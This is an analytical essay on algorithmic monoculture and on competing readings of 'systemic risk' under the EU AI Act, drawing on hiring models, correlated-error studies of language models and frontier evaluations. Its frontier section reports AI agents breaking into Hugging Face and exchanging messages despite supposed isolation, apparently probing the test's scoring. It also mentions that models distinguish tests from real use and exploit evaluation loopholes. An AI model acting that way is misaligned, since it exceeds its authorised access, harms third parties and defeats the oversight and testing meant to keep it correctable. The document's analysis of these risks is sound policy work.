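The five-employer example leaves out competition, because employers have limited places and an applicant can accept only one job. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) adds both limits. In its model, m firms each have the same number of places, and they fill every place because there are more applicants than places in total. The firms agree on what makes a good applicant, but they see only an estimate of each applicant's true value v, equal to v plus a random error X. Every firm makes an offer to each applicant whose estimate exceeds a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

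Under monoculture, all firms see the same estimate, so an applicant gets a job if

v + X > P(mono).

Under polyculture, she has m separate estimates and needs only the highest of them to clear the cutoff:

v + max(X₁, …, Xₘ) > P(poly).

Because applicants have several chances under polyculture, the monoculture cutoff, P(mono), would produce more hires than there are places. The polyculture cutoff, P(poly), is therefore higher, and the same number of people get jobs in both systems.

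Firms do worse under monoculture, when they all use the same estimate of each applicant. Under polyculture, when their estimates are independent, a growing number of firms leads to almost only the best applicants being selected, even if each firm's estimates are poor. This is because each applicant's highest score across many independent estimates distinguishes strong applicants from weak ones, provided very large errors are rare enough. Under monoculture, adding firms supplies no new information.

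Applicants fare better under monoculture in some respects. Anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm, so everyone who finds a job gets it at their favourite firm. Sending more applications brings no advantage, whereas under polyculture each one is another chance of an offer. Peng and Garg point out that American college applicants who applied to 15 or more colleges were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. But some strong applicants are more likely to get their first choice under monoculture and also more likely to end up with no offer.

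Suppose there are 1,000 qualified applicants in the five-employer example and only 800 jobs. With the shared tool, 200 people get no offer. With independent errors, practically all 1,000 would meet at least one employer's standards, but the employers cannot hire them all. They have to raise their standards or stop hiring, so 200 people still go without a job, though not the same 200 as with the shared tool.

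### The critics' case

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, and the philosopher Brian Hedden centre their reply to the exclusion objection on the number of jobs. They argue that comparisons like the five-employer example tacitly assume more jobs under polyculture. Rejection by one firm also doesn't imply rejection by all. If firms hire one after another from a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm is the first choice of the next.

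Hedden and Raghavan then consider whether monoculture is more likely to shut out an entire social group. Suppose 90 firms hire one person each from 100 candidates. Using 90 different algorithms doesn't necessarily protect a group, even if it is unlikely that all 90 are biased against it. A candidate whom every algorithm ranks second can still end up without a job if each firm's first choice is a different person. If nothing is known about the algorithms, the group's risk is the same in both systems. Monoculture is more dangerous if every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, and polyculture is more dangerous if none does. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in a single algorithm than in the interaction of 90.

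Another version of the objection is that a fixed shared ranking leaves each person either certain to get a job or with no chance of one, while under polyculture most people might have some chance. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires a chance for everyone when some candidates are better qualified. Even if it does, monoculture can come closer than polyculture to giving candidates the chances they deserve. If two candidates deserved chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger one for certain would be closer to that than tossing a coin.

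They also don't accept that monoculture must leave the same people unemployed year after year. A shared ranking changes when candidates gain qualifications or experience, and any change in who is at the bottom changes who goes without a job. Under polyculture, two firms with opposite rankings can both reverse them and still leave the same middle-ranked candidate unemployed.

Hedden and Raghavan's treatment of exclusion is persuasive for jobs, but it depends on the number of places being fixed. They also note that searches might fail when firms pursue the same candidates. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies this congestion. If all firms interview the highest-scoring applicants, every applicant gets the same answer from every firm, and the firms compete for the same few people. Welfare can improve greatly if firms anticipate this congestion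 and use the shared scores strategically.

Hedden and Raghavan also concede that film awards have no such limit, since every jury can choose the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice to later work. Medicine also lacks this limit, because diagnosing one patient correctly does not prevent a hospital from diagnosing another. If five hospitals read scans with the same model, a patient whose tumour the model misses gains little from seeking second opinions at the other four, and the five-employer arithmetic applies in full.

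#### Agency

Monoculture might give people less control over their lives. A rejected job applicant can usually improve her application before trying the next employer, but not if a central platform scores her once and sends the result to every employer. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a reasonable algorithm would account for new qualifications. They add that opportunities to try again often favour people with money and time.

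The opposite worry is that a single test encourages people to game it. When there are many different tests, a trick that works on one helps an applicant less than genuine improvement, which helps on all of them. But an applicant under polyculture can still pick one firm and learn to beat its test. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that considerations of agency can favor either arrangement and give no general reason to prefer polyculture.

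#### Information

Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of information more seriously. In both the 2021 and 2023 models, independent judgements can collectively select better people, and they accept this if the shared algorithm is about as good as each algorithm it replaces. One of their three replies is that human and machine judgements are never fully independent, so real polycultures benefit less than those in the models.

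Another reply is that the loss is limited when firms can choose freely among shared and private sources of advice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that in equilibrium, when no firm gains by switching its source, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best that any combination of choices could achieve. (The first author is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) If people whom other firms have already hired in equilibrium account for at least half of the value in the best combination, the bound holds. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available, and firms could collect it on average by switching sources. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be doing at least as well.

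The proof assumes that candidates never have negative value and that, for any two candidates, each source is at least as likely to rank them correctly as incorrectly. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens as sources depart from the second condition, and that the loss is unbounded if nothing limits the departure. The result is therefore most reassuring about random errors. The guarantee is weaker or absent for systematic faults, where the tool reliably puts the wrong candidate ahead, and these are the errors that make a shared model most worrying.

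The last reply is that a monoculture can incorporate the information of a polyculture. Developers could combine many algorithms into an ensemble, for example by averaging their scores. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people. Firms with separate estimates came close behind, and firms that shared one ordinary estimate did worse. However, an ensemble may be impractical if building it requires collecting every hiring manager's opinion.

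Hedden and Raghavan think the strongest objection may be that monoculture discourages exploration. Suppose a new training course is good, but the first few people hired from it happen to do badly. If all firms learn from the same records, they all stop hiring from the course and never discover that it is good. If each firm learns from its own records, some will have better luck and keep hiring from it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, for a simple choice between two options, shared information more often leaves society unable to tell which is better, provided the process runs long enough.

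Firms cannot all hire the same person, so some must try other candidates. In simulations of 200 hiring rounds with 100 candidates, separate information still led to better results than shared information. An ensemble again removed the disadvantage of sharing. Online platforms also deliberately experiment with options that look inferior, and a little variety in what users want can produce enough exploration without any planning.

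### Exclusion and breakdown

Hedden and Raghavan's three objections cover exclusion, agency and information. None concerns a sudden common fault, so their defence leaves the original farming analogy largely intact. It even makes the analogy more relevant in one respect. Firms that replace five separate tools with one ensemble may hire better people when it works normally, but a corrupted update would affect all the firms at once.

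Coinciding errors are the statistical cause of both exclusion and breakdown. In a table with a row for every person and a column for every firm, where a cross marks a wrongful rejection, exclusion is a row full of crosses. If that person is an ordinary job-seeker, the labour market continues to work, and employers may even be more profitable than before. A breakdown requires many rows to fill at the same time, or the full row to belong to someone others depend on, like the supplier in the shared-failure case.

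In both exclusion and breakdown, as in bank failures, the damage grows faster than the number of errors. Five rejections can do more damage when they all fall on one applicant than when they are spread across five. The damage from exclusion accumulates in one person's life, while the damage from a breakdown spreads to people about whom the model made no decision. Only breakdown is a systemic harm in the financial sense. Exclusion is systemic in its cause, because many decision-makers fail together, and it can be a grave injustice without threatening the system that produces it.

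Some remedies reduce only one of these dangers. A vendor that adds randomness to its scores spreads the rejections over more applicants, which reduces exclusion, but its customers remain just as dependent on it. Tools built separately and trained on different data would reduce both dangers.

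## The case for defining systemic risk by severe hazards of the most capable models

People who favour the severe-hazard reading worry about what a single model could do if it were good enough at dangerous tasks, so they want regulators to concentrate on the few most capable models. Shared algorithms, by contrast, can do harm even if each of them is mediocre.

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter tie systemic risk to the most capable models. The Code is a voluntary document that describes how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act. In a statement published with the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explain that they wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers. They consider the core of the Act's definition to be that the risk is specific to capabilities at or beyond the level of the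 most advanced models. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations covered a handful of models when the Act passed, but they warn that it could cover hundreds within a few years. They therefore asked the Commission to update the threshold and to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's page on the Code also describes systemic risks as "risks from the most advanced models".

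They and researchers who study frontier models make four arguments, some of which support the severe-hazard reading better than others.

### Dangers that appear first at the frontier

A dangerous new skill usually appears first in the most advanced models, when nobody yet knows how well existing defences will work against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, therefore concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of capability. It describes a dilemma for governments, which may entrench ineffective rules if they act early but leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

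The best measurements concern computer security. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On separate expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

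In May the institute tested a newer version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. This version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to the institute's announcement, quoted in ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Cooling Tower is closer to the attack case than The Last Ones because it includes operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The April version got stuck in that network's ordinary office computers.

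The improvement could be luck, because each version made only ten attempts. If the nine successes on The Last Ones had fallen at random among the twenty attempts, the newer version would have had six or more of them about 18% of the time. But an attacker may need only one success. At a rate of 3 in 10, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed 83% of the time, provided the failures did not alert anyone.

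The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute's staff had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The staff concluded that it could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems, but they could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The tests support the claim that dangerous skills appear first in the most advanced models, but they are much weaker evidence that one user could black out a region.

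In September 2026, OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capabilities on the company's own scale, the first of its models to reach that level. The rating is harder to interpret than an outside test because a company can gain from making its product sound formidable and lose from the restrictions that follow.

One weakness of the argument from the frontier is that a model that can take over a network can still do so after its competitors have overtaken it. Defenders of the severe-hazard reading can appeal to what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technologies. If criminals can choose among ten models with the same skill, restricting an eleventh achieves little. This is a good reason to examine the newest models first, but it does not make the existing ten safe.

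The danger also depends on how much computation a model uses. In the institute's tests, Mythos Preview kept improving as it used more computation, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. A user with a large budget might therefore get more out of an older model than its provider's tests suggested. The most dangerous model in a particular field also may not be a leading chatbot. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a model of proteins, meets many of the Act's criteria for systemic risk, although the Act is ambiguous about whether biological models count as general-purpose.

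### One misuse or escape can be enough

In finance, a modest initial loss becomes systemic because debts, shared assets or panic enlarge it, but a biological weapon made with an AI model's help can do enormous harm without a chain of failures among the model's users. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that general-purpose models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities, regardless of their intended use. The Act classifies an AI system that evaluates job candidates as "high-risk" because of its use, but the system's underlying model may become dangerous earlier, during training, if it learns to deceive people or get around safety measures.

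Kierans and colleagues compare this with nuclear power, where a single accident can cause more damage than the operator could pay for. A 1957 American law caps the industry's liability for an accident at the insurance available to it, but does not limit the damage an accident can do. The comparison fits the severe-hazard reading, since a reactor is dangerous even if it is the only one of its kind.

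*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses similar reasoning to sort laws. It treats two dangers as inherent in advanced general-purpose capabilities and absent from narrow AI systems. One is that a model could significantly increase somebody's ability to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The other is loss of control, which covers systems that people cannot reliably correct or shut down.

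The number of users still matters on this reading, but it affects the probability of the harm more than its size. Suppose one user in a million is willing and able to commit a catastrophic attack with a model's help. The chance that a model has at least one such user is about 10% with 100,000 users, 63% with a million and almost 100% with ten million. The attack would do the same damage in each case. A model with a modest number of customers can therefore be a serious danger, and an attacker could also use a stolen copy.

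A disaster requires more than capability, however. Bengio and colleagues stress that the likelihood and severity of a loss of control depend heavily on how important the processes around a deployed system are, what the system can access, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent (an AI system that takes actions by itself, such as running programs) may be able to rent more computers if it has access to a cloud service, unlike a customer-service chatbot without that access. Based on evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios.

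The argument shows that severe harm does not require many firms to depend on the same AI model. Such harm may still require other connections within society, such as the networks through which the blackout spreads in the attack case.

### What the provider can do before release

A firm that builds on a model usually sees only its own use of it. The provider can test the whole model, retrain it, restrict access or decide not to release it, all before thousands of firms rely on it. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the period before release is also the last good opportunity to take these steps. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall such a model once it is out, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

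Some models may be dangerous before they have any customers. Kierans and colleagues cite a warning that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods to speed up their research, where regulators cannot see them. Such a model would score zero on a measure of systemic risk that counted only customers.

Experts seem to agree that providers can do a great deal to reduce systemic risks. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists about 27 measures that providers could take against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN weapons, and harmful bias and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 70–86% agreed that assessing a model before deployment would be effective, and 62–87% agreed that an independent audit before deployment would be. Reporting incidents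 and sharing information about security threats had the most agreement, at 70–91%. More than nine in ten respondents thought each measure was technically feasible.

These figures are opinions, and respondents were asked to assume that the law required the measures and that competent regulators oversaw them. Only 8% of respondents came from industry. The survey covered only providers, so it doesn't show whether duties on downstream firms would work better.

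A requirement that makes a model safer for European customers may also benefit customers elsewhere. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that training one of these models is very expensive, so providers are unlikely to build a separate version for other markets to avoid the Code.

But Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so early testing could miss a dangerous capability before release.

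The provider's position is a strong reason to give it duties but a weaker reason to prefer the severe-hazard reading, because the provider is also best placed to correct a common fault in a popular model. Three of the four risks in the survey were not weapons or attacks. The argument favours the severe-hazard reading only to the extent that providers can test a model for weapons and hacking skills before release, when nobody yet knows how many firms will rely on it.

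### Dangers that somebody can test for

A provider that must prevent negative effects on "society as a whole" cannot know when it has finished, because almost any popular technology changes society and people disagree about which changes are harmful. Whether a model helps novices plan a biological attack is a much narrower question. Researchers can investigate it with an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with, for example, only the internet.

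The Code's safety chapter therefore requires signatories to assess four systemic risks in every case: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks. According to CSET, providers that follow the Code gain legal certainty and have less administrative work, since regulators presume that they comply with the Act.

Companies' own lists have tended to look similar. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's framework, which tracks CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy, meaning a model's ability to complete expert-level tasks by itself. The evaluation scored Microsoft only 25% on coverage of known risks and recommended better reasons for leaving out persuasion and loss of control. A short list makes clear what a provider has to test, but somebody still has to justify the omissions.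 Providers that write their own lists can leave out risks that are awkward to test or expensive to fix, which a common list like the Code's at least prevents.

The regulator's size is also a practical argument for this definition. Chloé Touzet of the safety organisation SaferAI thinks the EU's AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models because only about 35 of its staff work on enforcement (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A Commission official told Soares that the office's AI safety team had 38 people. That is two or three people for each of 15 providers, but only one for every eight models if the list grew to 300.

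A shortage of staff can justify starting with the most dangerous models, but it does not determine what "systemic risk" means. Similarly, a tax authority with few inspectors may audit the largest companies first, even though small companies also owe tax.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had not told them to attack Hugging Face. Soares described the incident as a real-world example of the systemic risk that the AI Act was meant to address. Experts saw it as an example of two dangers on the severe-hazard list, loss of control and cyberattacks.

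The first reports described a single agent. In August, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour (2026) and found that many had worked together. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from each other, exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) also attributes the attack to a swarm of agents.

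The severe-hazard reading fits the cause of the incident well. The agents could break in because the models were highly capable, and the developer did not keep them under control. This did not require the models to be widely adopted. The incident is evidence that the danger is real, but the harm was a security breach at one company, far smaller than the society-scale disasters this reading describes.

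Supporters of the correlated-failure reading can point to the 700 agents that acted together. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) lists correlated behaviour by agents among the new systemic risks and notes that macroprudential tools address human failures, not the interactions of software agents. Its claim that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional goes too far, since depositors in a bank run do not plan together to bring down the bank. But it is right that a rule written for bankers may not work for agents.

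It is unclear from the incident how far the shared models caused the joint attack. About 500 agents did not take part, so running on the same models did not make all of them behave alike. Those that did take part could have influenced each other through their messages. In finance terms, common exposure and contagion were both possible. To separate the two, investigators would have to repeat the test with agents that cannot communicate or that run on different models.

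All the agents also belonged to one company and took part in one test, whereas the correlated-failure reading concerns many separate users. If several hundred firms had each been running one of the agents when the agents began working together, the incident would have been a clear example under that reading too. Instead, it showed how such a failure could begin.

### Catastrophic risk under another name

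Someone could accept that these dangers deserve strict rules but still think "systemic" is the wrong word for them. In finance, a failure is systemic because of how the harm spreads as well as how large it is, whereas a catastrophe only has to be large. *Catastrophic Liability: Managing Systemic Risks in Frontier AI Development*, by Kierans and colleagues, uses "catastrophic" and "systemic" for many of the same scenarios.

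Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their systemic group contains only effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. They class cyberattacks, manipulation, and biological and chemical weapons as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction, so none of the Code's four specified systemic risks is in their systemic group. In their account, systemic risks result from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy. Their glossary adds that these risks arise from changes in behaviour, organisations or social structures "rather than directly from AI capabilities". They note twice that the AI Act uses the term differently.

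*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) uses the word more broadly. The team searched three academic databases, screened 1,452 unique documents and did a rapid review of 86. From these, they drew up 13 categories of risk and 50 sources that contribute to them. The categories include loss of control, environmental harm, discrimination and the suffering of animals. The table shows where several dangers belong in the two classifications.

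| Danger | Bengio and colleagues | Closest category in Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Warfare |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Security |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Control |
| Manipulation | Malicious use | Information |
| Job losses | Systemic risks | Economy |
| Many users relying on one model | No section of its own | None, but listed among the sources |

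The taxonomy supports the severe-hazard reading in one respect, since it includes all four of the Code's specified risks. But this result follows partly from the method. Uuk and colleagues adopted the AI Act's definition from the start, and their search terms included "catastrophic risk" and "existential risk" alongside "systemic risk", so the search cannot establish whether scholars consider these the same. The team also recorded the risks they found in the literature without judging whether each was plausible.

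In other respects the taxonomy fits the severe-hazard reading poorly. Most of its categories fall outside that reading's short list of weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. Uuk and colleagues also conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and usually build up gradually, like climate change, whereas the attack case has one main source and takes days.

Correlated failure appears in the taxonomy as a cause of harm. The 50 sources include algorithmic monoculture, dependence on particular providers, and common platforms that become central points of failure. This makes sense because "many users fail together" describes how something goes wrong, whereas "economy" and "security" describe what is harmed.

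The work of Bengio and colleagues also gives only limited support to the correlated-failure reading. Job losses from automation need no error and may be greatest if AI systems work well, so they are systemic in a sense that differs from both readings. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) came closer to the financial meaning, with a section on market concentration and single points of failure. It warned that a fault in one widely used model could affect finance, healthcare and other critical sectors, and found little research on how to predict or prevent this. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope and no such section, although it still describes the evidence on how AI systems interact with financial or healthcare systems as particularly sparse.

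### A legislator may define its own term

Defenders of the severe-hazard reading can reply that a legal definition applies within its own law, even if economists or scientific reports use the term differently. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that their usage differs from the one in finance, but they follow the AI Act because they expect it, as the first comprehensive AI law, to influence others.

The reply is sound in that a provider cannot escape its duties by showing that its model poses no systemic risk as banking textbooks define it. But the reply relies on the Act's definition, and the meaning of that definition is in dispute. Hacker and colleagues read the definition as requiring both high-impact capabilities and a risk that is significant and able to spread at scale across the value chain, so a dangerous capability alone would not satisfy it.

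Not everyone who negotiated the Act wanted a short list of systemic risks. In March 2025, representatives of the Parliament and the member states who had taken part in the negotiations wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they objected to a draft of the Code that made it voluntary to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. They insisted that these risks are systemic and that making their assessment voluntary "was never the intention" of the negotiations. Negotiators' recollections do not bind a court, but they count against the claim that the legislator plainly chose a few severe hazards.

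The term "systemic risk" can also mislead readers even when it is defined. A reader who knows it from finance will expect an assessment of who depends on whom and what would fail together. A hospital director who reads that a provider has found its model's systemic risks acceptable may conclude that her hospital can safely rely on the same model as every other hospital in the region. But the provider may have tested the model thoroughly for help with weapons and cyberattacks without ever asking how many hospitals use it. Other names for these dangers are available. Bengio and colleagues, for example, discuss weapons, hacking and loss of control as "emerging risks".

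## How far the errors of today's AI models coincide

The correlated-failure reading depends on the factual claim that the AI models different firms use tend to go wrong together. Discussions of this claim often confuse similar outputs, shared errors and simultaneous failure. Models have similar outputs when they answer in much the same way, whether or not the answers are right. They share errors when they get the same cases wrong. They fail simultaneously when many firms that rely on them suffer from the failure at about the same time. For example, five hospitals' models may word their reports almost identically and still make different mistakes. Even if all five models would miss the same rare tumour, they do not fail simultaneously if the patients who have it arrive years apart.

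Researchers have found in many tests that different models give similar outputs and share errors. They disagree about how much of the overlap in errors remains after allowing for questions that are hard for every model. Most of the evidence about simultaneous failures in real use concerns outages of the cloud services that run the models, which leave firms without an answer. There is much less evidence about wrong answers that many firms acted on.

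### A ratio for shared errors

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, gave the name outcome homogenization to a situation in which the same people get a bad result from every system they deal with. Their measure compares how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance:

H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) ÷ (F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₖ)

Here F₁ is the share of people that the first system fails, and so on. The product in the denominator is the expected rate of joint failure if the systems fail independently. If three systems each fail 10% of people, that expected rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all three actually fail the same 2% of people, the ratio is 20. A ratio of 1 means that joint failures are as common as expected by chance, and a ratio of 0 means that no person is failed by every system.

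The ratio is hard to interpret without the failure rates. In the example, a fifth of each system's failures are common to all three. If the systems each failed in only 1% of cases and still had a fifth of their failures in common, the ratio would be 2,000, because chance alone would produce a much smaller share of common failures.

### Shared data, shared models and commercial services

Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether shared components make systems fail the same people. In one experiment, they trained models on US census records to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same records or each on its own random sample. Models trained on the same records generally failed the same individuals more often, with some exceptions. Average accuracy was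 almost the same in both conditions, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

The results for shared foundation models were mixed. Bommasani and colleagues used CLIP, a foundation model for images, to build models that predicted whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. To their surprise, these models' errors coincided less than those of models trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs alone. They suggest that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. In a similar experiment with a language model, the method used to adapt the shared model also affected how far errors coincided. Two products built on the same base model will therefore not necessarily make the same mistakes.

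*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial services rather than laboratory models, using results from a 2020–2022 audit of services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM. The services recognised facial emotions, spoken commands, or positive and negative opinions in text. On each of the eleven datasets, the three services for the task all failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The table shows four of the datasets, with ratios calculated from the published failure rates.

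| Dataset | Failure rates of the three services | Expected joint failure | Observed joint failure | Ratio | Share of the best service's errors common to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 | 32% |
| Facial emotions (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 | 54% |
| Shopping reviews (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.09% | 3.9% | 43 | 50% |
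| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 0.004% | 1% | about 260 | about 53% |

The ratio for spoken commands is about 65 times the ratio for facial emotions, but in both cases all three services share about half of the best service's errors. Most of the difference between the ratios comes from how accurate the services are on each task.

Improving a single service did little to help the people whom every service failed. When one service became more accurate, 27% of the errors it could have corrected were on cases that the other two also got wrong, but only 10% of the errors it did correct were. Amazon's service for judging opinions corrected 303 errors on one dataset between 2020 and 2021, and at least one of the other two services had been right in every one of those cases.

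Toups and colleagues also compared models that diagnose skin conditions with board-certified dermatologists. The dermatologists' results were even more homogeneous than the models', so replacing human experts with AI models does not necessarily make judgements more correlated. But only the models' results became more homogeneous on images of darker skin.

### Language models

These early studies mostly tested specialised systems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models, mainly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair, they counted how often the two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

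| | HELM leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Agreement if models choose wrong answers at random | 33% | 12.7% |
| Average observed agreement | 60% | 42.3% |

This measure leaves out how often two models are wrong together, which H measures. Two models could rarely fail on the same question but always give the same wrong answer when they do. If the question is whether a supplier is solvent, there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong must agree. The measure is more informative when many wrong answers are possible, such as when models must name the weakest of ten suppliers.

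Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models err more alike, even when they come from different companies. They estimate from HELM benchmark results that, when both are wrong, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

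The team also asked 20 models to rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% would get none. Using different models therefore prevented much of the exclusion, but far from all. Some of the 20% may have been unsuitable for the job.

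In a second simulation, each firm had one job to fill. Among the arrangements that used language models, firms found the best-qualified people when each used a recent model from one of five companies. These models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed this.

Shared errors also make AI models worse at checking each other. A model that grades another's answers will accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. A firm that uses a second AI model to catch the first one's errors may therefore miss errors that both models make.

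Newer models show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. On RewardBench, a standard test of such judges, the errors of frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. The correlation between a frontier model and an open-weight model was only 0.07. On a second dataset about safety, GPT, Claude and Grok models still shared more errors than the open-weight judges did, but Gemini models hardly did. The experiment did not identify the cause.

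If 300 firms used models whose errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.42, the variance in the number of firms that err would be about 127 times as high as with independent errors, by the formula given earlier for banks. On RewardBench, replacing one frontier provider with another would do little to reduce the variance. Adding an open-weight model would help more, but the open-weight judges were less accurate.

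### How much agreement to expect

All these comparisons need an assumed baseline for how often independent models would agree. The simplest baseline uses only the models' average failure rates, and it can make unrelated models look as if they share a fault.

Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. Three models always get the easy questions right, and each has a 50% chance of getting any hard question right, independently of the others. Each model fails 10% of the test, so the simple baseline predicts that all three will fail together on 0.1% of it. But all three fail an eighth of the hard questions, which is 2.5% of the test. The ratio is 25, higher than the 20 in the first example, even though one model's error on a question doesn't make another's more likely.

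Tempting wrong answers have a similar effect. Suppose each question has three wrong answers, and three quarters of the models that err choose one of them, while an eighth choose each of the other two. Two models that err independently will choose the same wrong answer 59% of the time (0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125²), close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. They acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and that some questions are harder than others.

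Jo and colleagues tested how much difficulty matters by reanalysing data from the same two leaderboards. They used item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions together. In its simplest form, the probability that model j answers question i correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, and aᵢ measures how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is a standard curve that turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues then looked for agreement that this formula could not explain. Once they allowed difficulty to vary, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

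This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors hardly seemed correlated, because a question that all of them failed counted as hard even if other companies' models could answer it. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as models from other companies were added. A shared weakness is therefore hardest to detect when every model in the sample has it. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

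One study could not determine whether the HELM models share more errors than the difficulty of the questions explains. It concluded that some monoculture exists among the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, because their clusters matched developers and model families better than the subjects the models were good at.

Toups and colleagues defend the simple baseline by arguing that difficulty depends on who is answering. They easily labelled the faces that all three commercial services got wrong. If an analyst calls such faces "hard" and corrects for difficulty, the measurement leaves out the weakness that the services share.

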